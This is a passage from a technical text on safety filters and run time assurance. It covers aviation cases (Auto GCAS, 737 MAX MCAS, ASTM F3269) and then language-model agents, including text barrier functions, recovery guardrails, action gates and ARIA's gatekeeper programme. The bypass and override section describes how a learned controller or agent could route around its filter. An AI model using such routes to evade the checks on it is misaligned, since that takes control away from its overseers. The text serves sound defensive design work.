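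Even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most interventions are unnecessary. Suppose an aircraft gets into real danger once in 100,000 flight hours and the filter always responds, but it also intervenes unnecessarily once in 10,000 hours. Then ten of every eleven interventions are false alarms. Hobbs and colleagues contrast collision avoidance, where an unnecessary manoeuvre disrupts the mission, with lift doors, where failing to detect a person is much worse than reopening the door unnecessarily.

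Invasiveness is how much the filter interferes with the primary controller. Hobbs and colleagues suggest several measures, and these can rank the same two filters differently. In the earlier comparison of a Simplex switch and a barrier filter, the primary controller demanded full acceleration at all four updates:

| Measure | Simplex | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|
| Updates at which the filter intervened | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
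| Average change to the command | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Largest change to the command | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Time available at the first intervention | 0.025 s | 0.22 s |

Time available is how much longer the controller could have continued before recovery became impossible. Simplex is less invasive by three of the measures, but its largest correction is bigger, and a passenger would feel it more. The size of the safe set is another measure, because a larger set leaves the controller more room. Engineers should choose the measures before testing, or they may be tempted to report only the ones that favour their design.

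### What aviation standards and authorities ask

Aviation regulators normally want evidence about how a component was designed, which is hard to provide for a neural network. The standard F3269, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers an alternative for unmanned aircraft. The unverified component, called the complex function, needs no such evidence if four trusted components surround it:

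- an input manager, which checks incoming data for errors such as values out of range or "not a number"
- a safety monitor, which decides when to intervene
- one or more recovery functions, which play the role of the backup controller
- a switch, which passes on exactly one output at any time.

A safety assessment of the whole aircraft determines how rigorously the designer must develop these four components. The designer must also measure every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, prevent harmful jolts when the switch changes over, and detect failures in the trusted components.

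The standard also requires the designer to work out where the protection applies. Let $D_{RF_i}$ be the set of states in which recovery function $i$ provably works, and $D_{M_j}$ the states in which monitor $j$ provably detects trouble. The coverage is

$$D_{RTA}=\Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big)\cap\Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big),$$

and the aircraft may rely on run time assurance only inside this set. The formula doesn't pair monitors with recoveries. Designers should therefore also check that, in every covered state, some recovery suits the danger that the monitor has detected.

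The ASTM standard recommends an agreed false-alarm rate and measures against chatter. It also advises against using run time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function. The arrangement is meant to let the maker of a certified aircraft upgrade the complex function with few changes to the approval, which would suit learned controllers well. But the standard does not cover the integration of hardware and software, so following it is not enough to show complete mediation.

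ASTM, which is a standards body rather than a regulator, noted in its 2021 standard that there was no accepted official guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such components. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications cover only supervised and unsupervised learning, in systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Reinforcement learning is to be added later, so the proposal does not yet cover many of the learned controllers discussed here.

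A further proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the agency also wants to encourage "controlled experimentation" with AI where the risk is lower. A conference paper by EASA (2026), presented in September, still lists the 2025 specifications as a proposal. A developer therefore can't assume that a proven filter will be enough to get a learned flight controller approved.

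### The F-16's ground-collision system

The best-documented safety filter in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control from the pilot when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. On 5 May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g. Flying at more than 400 knots, the aircraft went into a dive and fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the instructor, flying nearby, ordered the student to recover three times. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

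The designers ranked their requirements in an order that may seem surprising:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not damage the aircraft or make it uncontrollable. It stays inactive during refuelling, at very low speed and whenever it detects a failure in a subsystem it depends on. The pilot can interrupt a recovery.
2. **Do not interfere.** The system stays inactive during landings. The pilot can turn it off or choose a setting with smaller safety margins for low flying.
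3. **Prevent collisions.** Only here do the rules described earlier for starting and ending a recovery come in.

Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The designers therefore measured interference by time available, where zero means that the recovery path just touches the ground, and took their limit of 1.5 seconds from the pilot study mentioned earlier. In the 2016 dive, the aircraft was falling by more than 900 feet a second, so it would fall about 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

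Engineers need to take care when copying the rule about subsystem failures, because the F-16 still has a trained pilot flying it after its system disables itself. If the filter around a learned controller disables itself, the machine runs on the untrusted controller alone. A robot that can safely stop should do so when its filter fails, and a drone should land under a separate backup.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped develop the system. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, up from 10 aircraft and 11 pilots in an earlier AFRL count. AFRL attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of those deaths. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths.

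The count of rescues is strong evidence that the system saves lives, but it isn't a success rate because it leaves out any failures. Even with no failures, 11 successes in a row would be statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 24%. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes nearly three decades of research behind the system, although the F-16 version uses only one fixed manoeuvre. The technology moved to the F-35 in 2019, according to AFRL.

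### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS was meant to make the aircraft handle as regulators required, so it was not strictly a safety filter. But like a filter, it acted on the controls without a command from the pilots, and its designers expected it to make flying safer.

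In October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave readings about 21 degrees too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report that MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a similar failure on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 killed 157 people.

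Both aircraft had switches that could stop MCAS. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely. But the pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS, so the next crew had to diagnose a function they had not been told about. The Ethiopian crew used the switches, but these also cut power to the motor that pilots normally use to adjust the tail, and at high speed the crew could not turn the manual wheel. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

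| | F-16 system | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty data | Looks for failures and stays inactive if it finds one | Acted on a single sensor |
| End of the intervention | When the aircraft is clear of the ground | Repeated while the false reading lasted |
| Pilots' knowledge | Training and a display in the cockpit | No explanation in the manuals |
| Switching it off | Leaves the pilot with normal controls | Also disabled the electric trim |

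The redesigned MCAS, which the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in 2020, compares the readings from both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the readings rise too high, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. These changes bring it much closer to the F-16's "do no harm" rule.

An off switch is useful only if people know when to use it, have time to do so, and still have working controls afterwards.

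### Bypass and override

An unfiltered command reaches a motor when the learned controller bypasses the filter or a person overrides it. A bypass is a fault, because every safety proof assumes that the learned controller's commands pass through the filter. The trusted system includes override as a planned mode, in which an authorised person takes responsibility for the machine.

An override and a bypass are easy to confuse in a real design. If a message on the vehicle's network can turn the filter off, and the learned controller can send messages on that network, the override is also a bypass. A key switch wired directly to the filter avoids this.

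Engineers must also plan how the filter comes back on. An invariance proof requires the machine to start inside the safe set. If a person overrides the car's filter and drives at speed 2 when the car is 1.75 units from the wall, turning the filter back on will not prevent the crash. The filter should check the state before it reports that protection has resumed. If the state is outside the safe set, it should use the backup.

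The best argument for a filter that nobody can disable is that people tend to disable protection when it is most needed. The F-16 student was unconscious and could not have decided anything. Conscious operators may be hurried, overconfident or under orders to keep production going, and they may forget to turn the filter back on. An intruder could also target the off switch. Where stopping is safe, as it usually is for a warehouse robot, a mistaken intervention delays work by only a few minutes, so there is little to gain from letting staff disable the filter.

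People who want an override can reply that every filter depends on a specification, a model and sensors, any of which may be wrong. The 737 MAX crews could see that the aircraft was diving, while MCAS had only a false reading. Breaking a limit is also sometimes the safest choice. A car whose filter forbids crossing a solid line may have to cross it to escape a fire. Hobbs and colleagues also report that being able to turn off the F-16's system helped pilots trust it, so the switch may have increased how long the system was on.

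The case for an override is therefore strongest where stopping is dangerous and a trained person has independent information and enough time to act. Many machines with learned controllers meet none of these conditions. For example, a person watching a fleet of delivery robots has no time to judge a collision half a second away, and the robots can stop safely.

A justified override should hand control to the person or to a backup. The F-16's switch does this because the pilot whom the filter restrains is also the person in charge. With a learned controller these roles are separate, and turning off the filter while the controller stays in control would leave the least trusted component unrestricted. The override should also cover only the limit in question, expire after a set time and be logged. An emergency stop needs none of these restrictions if stopping is safe, because it takes control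 away from the learned controller and leaves the filter running.

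## Applying the method to language-model agents

An agent built on a language model acts by writing requests to software tools, such as a browser or a payment service, and reading the replies. If the requests control a machine, the earlier methods still apply. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes ordinary barrier filters that adjust a language model's commands before they reach the actuators. An agent that buys goods or edits files is harder to filter, because we have no equations that predict how a shop or an office will respond to its actions.

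### The ingredients without an equation

Suppose an agent pays a small company's bills, and its only limit is that the bank balance must not fall below zero. The account holds £1,000 and no income is due. The agent signs a contract that costs £300 a month and takes four months to cancel. The balance is still positive, but the company now owes £1,200 and will be overdrawn in the fourth month whatever the agent does next. A filter that subtracted promised payments from the balance would have refused the contract.

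The state therefore has to include the promises as well as the balance, and an agent knows both only through text. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) distinguishes the true state of the world from the agent's internal state, which is what the model has encoded from its recent observations and actions. Wang and colleagues warn that an internal state can contain enough information for the task but too little for safety. For example, an agent needs the amount and due date to pay a bill, but it also needs the notice period to judge whether a contract is safe to sign.

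The consequences of using some tools are easy to model. A ledger program can calculate exactly how a payment changes a balance. For consequences that can't be calculated, such as a supplier's reaction to an angry email, designers can use a simulator or a learned model. Wang and colleagues point out that a planner searching for the best action tends to favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Repeated proposals create the same danger.

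Limits such as a budget or a list of permitted folders are simple to enforce because a computer already records the relevant data. There is no such record for a rule like "do not mislead customers", so designers usually train a classifier to score the text, and the filter enforces a limit on that score.

The safe set again depends on the backup action. For the bill-paying agent, the backup action is to sign nothing new and cancel whatever it can. For a chatbot, it can be to stop, since a finished reply cannot get worse. Stopping is less safe for an agent that is halfway through moving a database. An agent cannot unsend an email, so the filter has to check it before it goes out.

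Complete mediation is the part of the method that transfers best to language-model agents. If only the filter has the bank password, the agent cannot pay anyone without going through the filter. But an agent that can run its own code may have routes the designer overlooked, so the filter has to cover network access as well as the payment tool.

### Barrier functions on text

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, treat the text so far as the state $x$ and each new token $t$ as the input. A classifier rates how negative, neutral and positive the text is, and the barrier function is

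$$h(x)=s_{\text{pos}}(x)-\max\{s_{\text{neg}}(x),\,s_{\text{neu}}(x)\}.$$

If $x\oplus t$ is the text with the token added, the filter allows only tokens that satisfy

$$h(x\oplus t)\ \ge\ \gamma\,h(x),\qquad 0\le\gamma\le 1.$$

For example, if the score is 0.5 and $\gamma=0.8$, the next token can't lower the score below 0.4. With $\gamma=0$ the filter is an ordinary blocklist, which rejects only tokens that would make the score negative. With $\gamma=1$ it rejects every token that would lower the score. The filter sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and scales up the others in proportion. This is the smallest change to the model's probabilities that obeys the rule, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much two distributions differ.

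If the opening text has a non-negative score and the filter always finds an allowed token, every later text also has a non-negative score. For a machine, engineers would establish the second condition by proving that the safe set is control invariant. Miyaoka and Inoue assume that an allowed token always exists for their classifier.

In the first experiment, the language model Llama 3 continued the sentence "Everyone says you will be a good researcher in the future, but". The blocklist rejected about 210 tokens per text, compared with 138 for $\gamma=0.2$ and 162 for $\gamma=0.7$. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, then used 50 openings from Reddit posts that the unfiltered model had continued in a non-positive way. A second language model scored the results from 0 to 1:

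| Filter | Tokens rejected per text | Positiveness | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.242 | 0.375 |
| $\gamma=0$ (blocklist) | 368 | 0.368 | 0.358 |
| $\gamma=0.2$ | 299 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| $\gamma=0.4$ | 469 | 0.363 | 0.364 |
| $\gamma=0.6$ | 335 | 0.350 | 0.347 |
| $\gamma=0.8$ | 575 | 0.385 | 0.327 |
| $\gamma=1$ | 10,500 | 0.660 | 0.324 |

The filter clearly made the texts more positive, but the barrier condition added little to a plain blocklist until $\gamma$ reached 1. Two of the intermediate settings rejected fewer tokens than the blocklist and two rejected more. At $\gamma=1$, one text ended in a string of hashtags, including "#lovely #fun #easter". The filter allowed this because the classifier rated the text as positive, and the filter checked nothing else.

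The classifier was also trained on whole texts, so its scores for fragments such as "It is a" are unreliable. A token-by-token filter may block "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" at the word "clumsy". Miyaoka and Inoue therefore also tried a version that scores three tokens at once. With two acceptable candidates to choose from at each step, all of its texts were positive. A rival method that picks the better of two unfiltered candidates failed in 30% of cases, but had no failures with five candidates.

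Other researchers apply barrier functions inside the network. *BarrierSteer* (2026) treats the network's internal activations as the state and corrects them as the model generates text. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* proves that controlling only the first token is enough to make any function that meets mild conditions a barrier function. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) reports a similar result for toxicity classifiers, which holds for almost every choice of the model's weights. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) object that existing filters let text come arbitrarily close to the toxicity threshold, and they derive a filter that maintains a fixed margin.

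These theorems partly establish that an acceptable correction exists, but they cannot establish that the classifier detects toxic text. A margin in the classifier's score does not help when it rates an insult as friendly.

### Recovering instead of refusing

Pandya and colleagues define failure by what happens in the world, such as a crash or an overspent budget, and not by the wording of the agent's output. They use the safety value function from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, with the agent's internal state $z$ in place of position and speed. If $\ell(s)$ is the margin to failure in world state $s$, the value of taking action $a$ is

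$$Q(z,a)=\min\{\ell(s'),\ \mathbb{E}[V(z')]\},\qquad V(z)=\max_a Q(z,a),$$

where $s'$ and $z'$ are the next states. The guardrail passes an action with a positive $Q$ and otherwise substitutes its own fallback action. To build it, Pandya and colleagues trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Training only approximates $Q$, so the result has no proof of safety.

In the main test, a simulated car had to pass obstacles, and the model received only a written description of the scene. When the guardrail's fallback did all the steering, the car reached its goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a filter that had access to the exact state and 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. However, the guardrail overestimated its fallback's ability to recover, flagging only 56% of the actions from which the fallback then failed to recover.

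The most useful result from Pandya and colleagues is their comparison with a filter that only refuses. They trained a classifier in the style of LlamaGuard, a common filter for chatbot output, to predict whether the next step would cause a failure. Its only response was to stop the simulation, which gave it the lowest failure rate but no more successful runs than the unguarded agent. Adding a recovery policy hardly helped, because a warning one step ahead often came too late to recover. A filter that measures a car's distance from a wall but ignores its speed has the same fault.

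The other tests are weaker evidence. In a simulated shop, the agent could remove at most five items from an overfull basket before checkout. The guardrail kept seven of eight baskets within the $50 budget, while the model it was built from kept five. GPT-4o also kept seven within budget, without special training.

In another test, the guardrail advised a second language model that simulated a driver. Its advice cut failures from 54.7% to 25.4%, or from 67.8% to 57.1% when the driver responded only to urgent warnings. But Pandya and colleagues had given the guardrail the correct manoeuvre, so the test measured only how well it phrased the advice.

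The method also needs a simulator that reliably reports harmful outcomes, and many agents' environments don't have one. The limits are fixed during training, so a new budget rule could require retraining the guardrail.

### Gates for proposed actions

A gate checks an agent's proposed action against written rules before it is carried out. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes several gates that run alongside an agent. In AgentSpec, for example, a developer writes rules that each have a trigger, a condition and an enforcement action. GuardAgent turns plain-language requests into executable checks.

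ADMITBench itself is a test for language models that advise the operators of chemical plants. It starts from the observation that a model can diagnose a fault correctly and still recommend a dangerous response. The model's advice goes into a structured record, which has to pass five gates. For a reactor that is losing its cooling, they might work as follows:

| Gate | What it checks | Example of a failure |
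|---|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and fits the plant's description | It names a valve that does not exist |
| T1 | The evidence is valid and current | It relies on a suspect flow meter |
| T2 | The advice addresses the relevant hazard | It ignores the rising temperature |
| T3 | The action is within the model's authority and the plant's procedures | An adviser issues a direct command |
| T4 | The predicted consequences are acceptable | The reactor overheats before the action takes effect |

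A record that fails any gate gets no score, so a persuasive explanation cannot make up for an unsafe action. Records that pass receive a weighted average in which predicted physical consequences count for 30%. The plant's description sets the period that the T4 check must cover, so the model cannot choose a shorter one that leaves out delayed harm. Checking a reading, holding the plant steady and calling a supervisor all count as proper actions. In one distillation column case, the model lacks the authority to act and has to escalate.

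ADMITBench proposes a way to judge a model's advice by evaluating recorded advice offline, without intervening between the model and the plant. Misra and colleagues state that it is not a switching controller and "does not inherit the formal safety guarantees" of run time assurance. The first release contains two plant descriptions, both by the same project, and no results for any language model.

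Even so, the T4 gate is closer to a classical filter than a text classifier is, because it can simulate the plant's physics. To become a live filter, it would have to finish each simulation in time and control every route to the valves. Someone would also have to show that a backup could still recover the plant at the end of the simulated period. Otherwise, the gate could approve an action whose harm begins after that period ends.

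### The gatekeeper proposal

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a three-part approach to guaranteeing the safety of AI systems in general. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the car in front of the wall, the world model would be the equations of motion, the specification would be the rule against touching the wall, and the proof would be the invariance proof.

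David Dalrymple, who co-wrote the paper, led an attempt to build this at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) argues that testing covers only a finite sample of questions, while users can use a model in endless other ways. Dalrymple wanted a bound on the probability of harm that holds for every plausible starting condition. For example, a specification might limit the probability that the system injures someone who would have been unharmed if the system had done nothing.

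The programme called its safeguard a gatekeeper and planned to build it largely from advanced AI models. Some would help experts write the world model and the specification. Others would search for proofs, which a small, formally verified program would check. As in black-box Simplex, the part that does the difficult search would not have to be trusted. A further training process would produce a controller that is easy to verify, with a backup policy for when verification fails. During operation, monitors would compare incoming data with the world model, much as the plant check in ModelPlex does.

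Dalrymple also hoped to persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only inside such systems. In his simplified model of their incentives, they would agree only if the approach made powerful AI safe to use within about 15 years and delivered more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value in the meantime.

### Why ARIA changed course

In November 2025, ARIA stopped the selection process for an £18 million award to develop the gatekeeper's machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He wrote that ordinary development would soon supply many of the abilities the award was meant to fund, and he thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have been selected.

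Nora Ammann published the programme's new thesis in May 2026, in the second version of *Safeguarded AI*. The £18 million has gone into open-source tools that help AI agents and people write models, specifications and proofs. Ammann thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to advanced AI.

It is starting with cybersecurity. HACMS had shown that verified software could withstand determined attackers, but the effort needed to prove software correct has grown steeply with the size of the software. Ammann expects AI to reduce that effort, and thinks the need is urgent because AI is getting better at attacking computers. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, many of which now use the internet to send data that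 once travelled on dedicated wires.

Ammann's list of possible later applications still includes filters, in systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller and are certified as a whole. She also notes that as machines take over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check.

### The dispute over models and specifications

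Critics think the approach fails at those assumptions. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the position paper's authors, names Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive critics. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

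Dickson's argument starts from the fact that proofs are about symbols. NASA's engineers exhaustively checked the design of a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars. The check ruled out certain design errors but proved nothing about the parachute, the terrain or a broken transistor. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in a Mars mission. Despite huge investment in self-driving cars, still no maker can prove that its car will not crash.

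The dangers people fear most from AI are harder to model than a landing. The position paper suggests proving that a DNA synthesis machine keeps the risk of harmful uses below a set bound. Predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. The effects of misinformation may be even harder to model, because they depend on what readers believe and do.

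Supporters say that strong guarantees are necessary because attackers will search for any weakness, but critics argue that a difference between the model and the world is itself a weakness attackers would look for.

Supporters reply that attackers are a bigger problem for the alternative, testing, because no amount of it can cover every line of attack. The guarantee they propose can be an upper bound on a probability rather than a promise of certainty, and the world model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy. Dalrymple wanted early applications in fields where the science is settled and small errors do not overwhelm the predictions, which rules out most of the critics' examples. Supporters can answer Hatfield-Dodds that a written model lets other experts find the danger it leaves out, and Dalrymple's thesis requires human teams to audit the model.

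A filter can also be safe without an exact model if it is cautious enough. For example, a DNA synthesizer could accept only sequences from an approved list, without anyone having to simulate a human body. But it would block a lot of harmless research, and someone would still have to decide what belongs on the list.

The critics make the stronger case about biology and human behaviour, where nobody has shown a model good enough to support such a proof. Their objection is much weaker for software, because a program is already a formal object and the main gap is between the program and the hardware that runs it. Engineers could realistically prove that the bill-paying agent's filter never approves a payment that breaks its budget rule, but they have no comparable way to prove that the agent's emails will not mislead a supplier.
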